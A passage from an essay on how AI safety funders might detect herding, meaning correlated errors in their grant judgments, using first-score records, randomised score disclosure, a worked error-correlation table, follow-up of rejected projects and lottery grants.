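Two funders with good judgment may support many of the same projects without copying each other. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are excellent, and two funders each recognise all 20 but can afford only 10. If each picks 10 of the 20 at random, they will share five grantees on average, compared with one if each had picked 10 of all 100 at random.

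Funders can also herd when their grants don't overlap. If two funders split one adviser's list between them, they will have no grantees in common but will repeat all the adviser's mistakes. Wang makes a similar point about selection rules. Choosing papers by average score and by disagreement gave lists that shared only 67 of 686 papers, but the small overlap didn't show whether disagreement contained any information of its own.

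### How funders could measure it

The easiest step is to keep everyone's first scores and compare them with the final ones, which would show who changed their scores and by how much. Funders could do this in their next round because it needs no information about outcomes. Wang couldn't separate reviewers' first impressions from opinions they formed during discussion, because the conference data had no record of revisions.

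Scores can also converge because evaluators learn something. If someone points out that an applicant has already published the proposed work, everybody should lower their score. Evaluators can record why they changed their minds, but people are good at finding reasons afterwards. A better test would give all the evaluators the same new facts and show a random half of them the other evaluators' scores. Any extra convergence in that half would come from seeing the scores.

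To find out whether funders share errors, someone must compare their first scores with what the projects later achieved. In this small example, an assessor scores the outcomes on the same scale.

| Project | Outcome | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ana's scores have a correlation of 0.97 with Ben's and 0.81 with Carla's, so all three seem to agree. Subtracting the outcomes from the scores leaves their errors, which are −2, +1, +2 and −1 for Ana, −1, +2, +1 and −2 for Ben, and +1, +2, −1 and −2 for Carla. Ana's errors have a correlation of 0.8 with Ben's and zero with Carla's, so a donor who has already heard from Ana would learn much more from Carla than from Ben.

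Four projects are far too few to estimate how strongly funders' errors are correlated. Even with 30 projects, an estimate of 0.3 would be consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.6. If the correlation is zero, five funders' judgments are as informative as five independent ones, but if it is 0.6, they are only as informative as about 1.5. With 300 projects, the range would narrow to about 0.19 to 0.40. No single AI safety funder is likely to have 300 comparable grants with known outcomes, so several would need to combine their records.

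Funders would also need to follow the projects that everyone rejected, because shared mistakes do the most damage there. A researcher could keep a confidential list of these projects and check two or three years later what the applicants had done. The funders shouldn't see the list while they are still making decisions, because seeing it could cause the herding that the list is meant to help measure.

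Rejected applicants who found no other funding may have no results to show, even if their ideas were good. Kolev and colleagues compared the Gates Foundation's grantees with applicants who scored well but were not funded, which helps separate the effect of the money from the quality of the applicant. A lottery allows a cleaner comparison because chance decides who gets a grant. Funders could set aside a small sum for grants awarded by lottery among low-risk projects they had all rejected. If some of the winning projects did very well, the funders would have direct evidence of what they had missed.

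### Slow and disputed outcomes

Judgments about AI safety grants are hard to check against results. Research may take years to affect how companies build AI, and by then the evaluators and the technology may both have changed. Funding also influences the outcome. A laboratory with five funders can hire better people than one with none, so its success may seem to confirm the funders' judgment when it partly resulted from their money.

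Errors in measuring outcomes can make independent funders look as if they herd. Suppose five funders' errors are independent, each with a variance of 1, and the assessor's error in scoring the outcomes also has a variance of 1. Subtracting the same mistaken outcome from every funder's score adds the same error to all of them. The funders' errors then appear to have a correlation of 0.5 (1 / (1 + 1)) instead of zero.

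Several assessors can reduce that problem if they make different mistakes, but some disputes are about values or what makes AI dangerous. One assessor may think a campaign for stricter AI laws saved lives, while another thinks it provoked a backlash. Averaging their scores would hide the dispute. It would be better to calculate the funders' errors separately under each assessor's view, and to trust a finding of shared error more if it appears under both. For narrower questions, such as whether a team finished its software and whether other researchers use it, funders can agree on a test before they make the grant.
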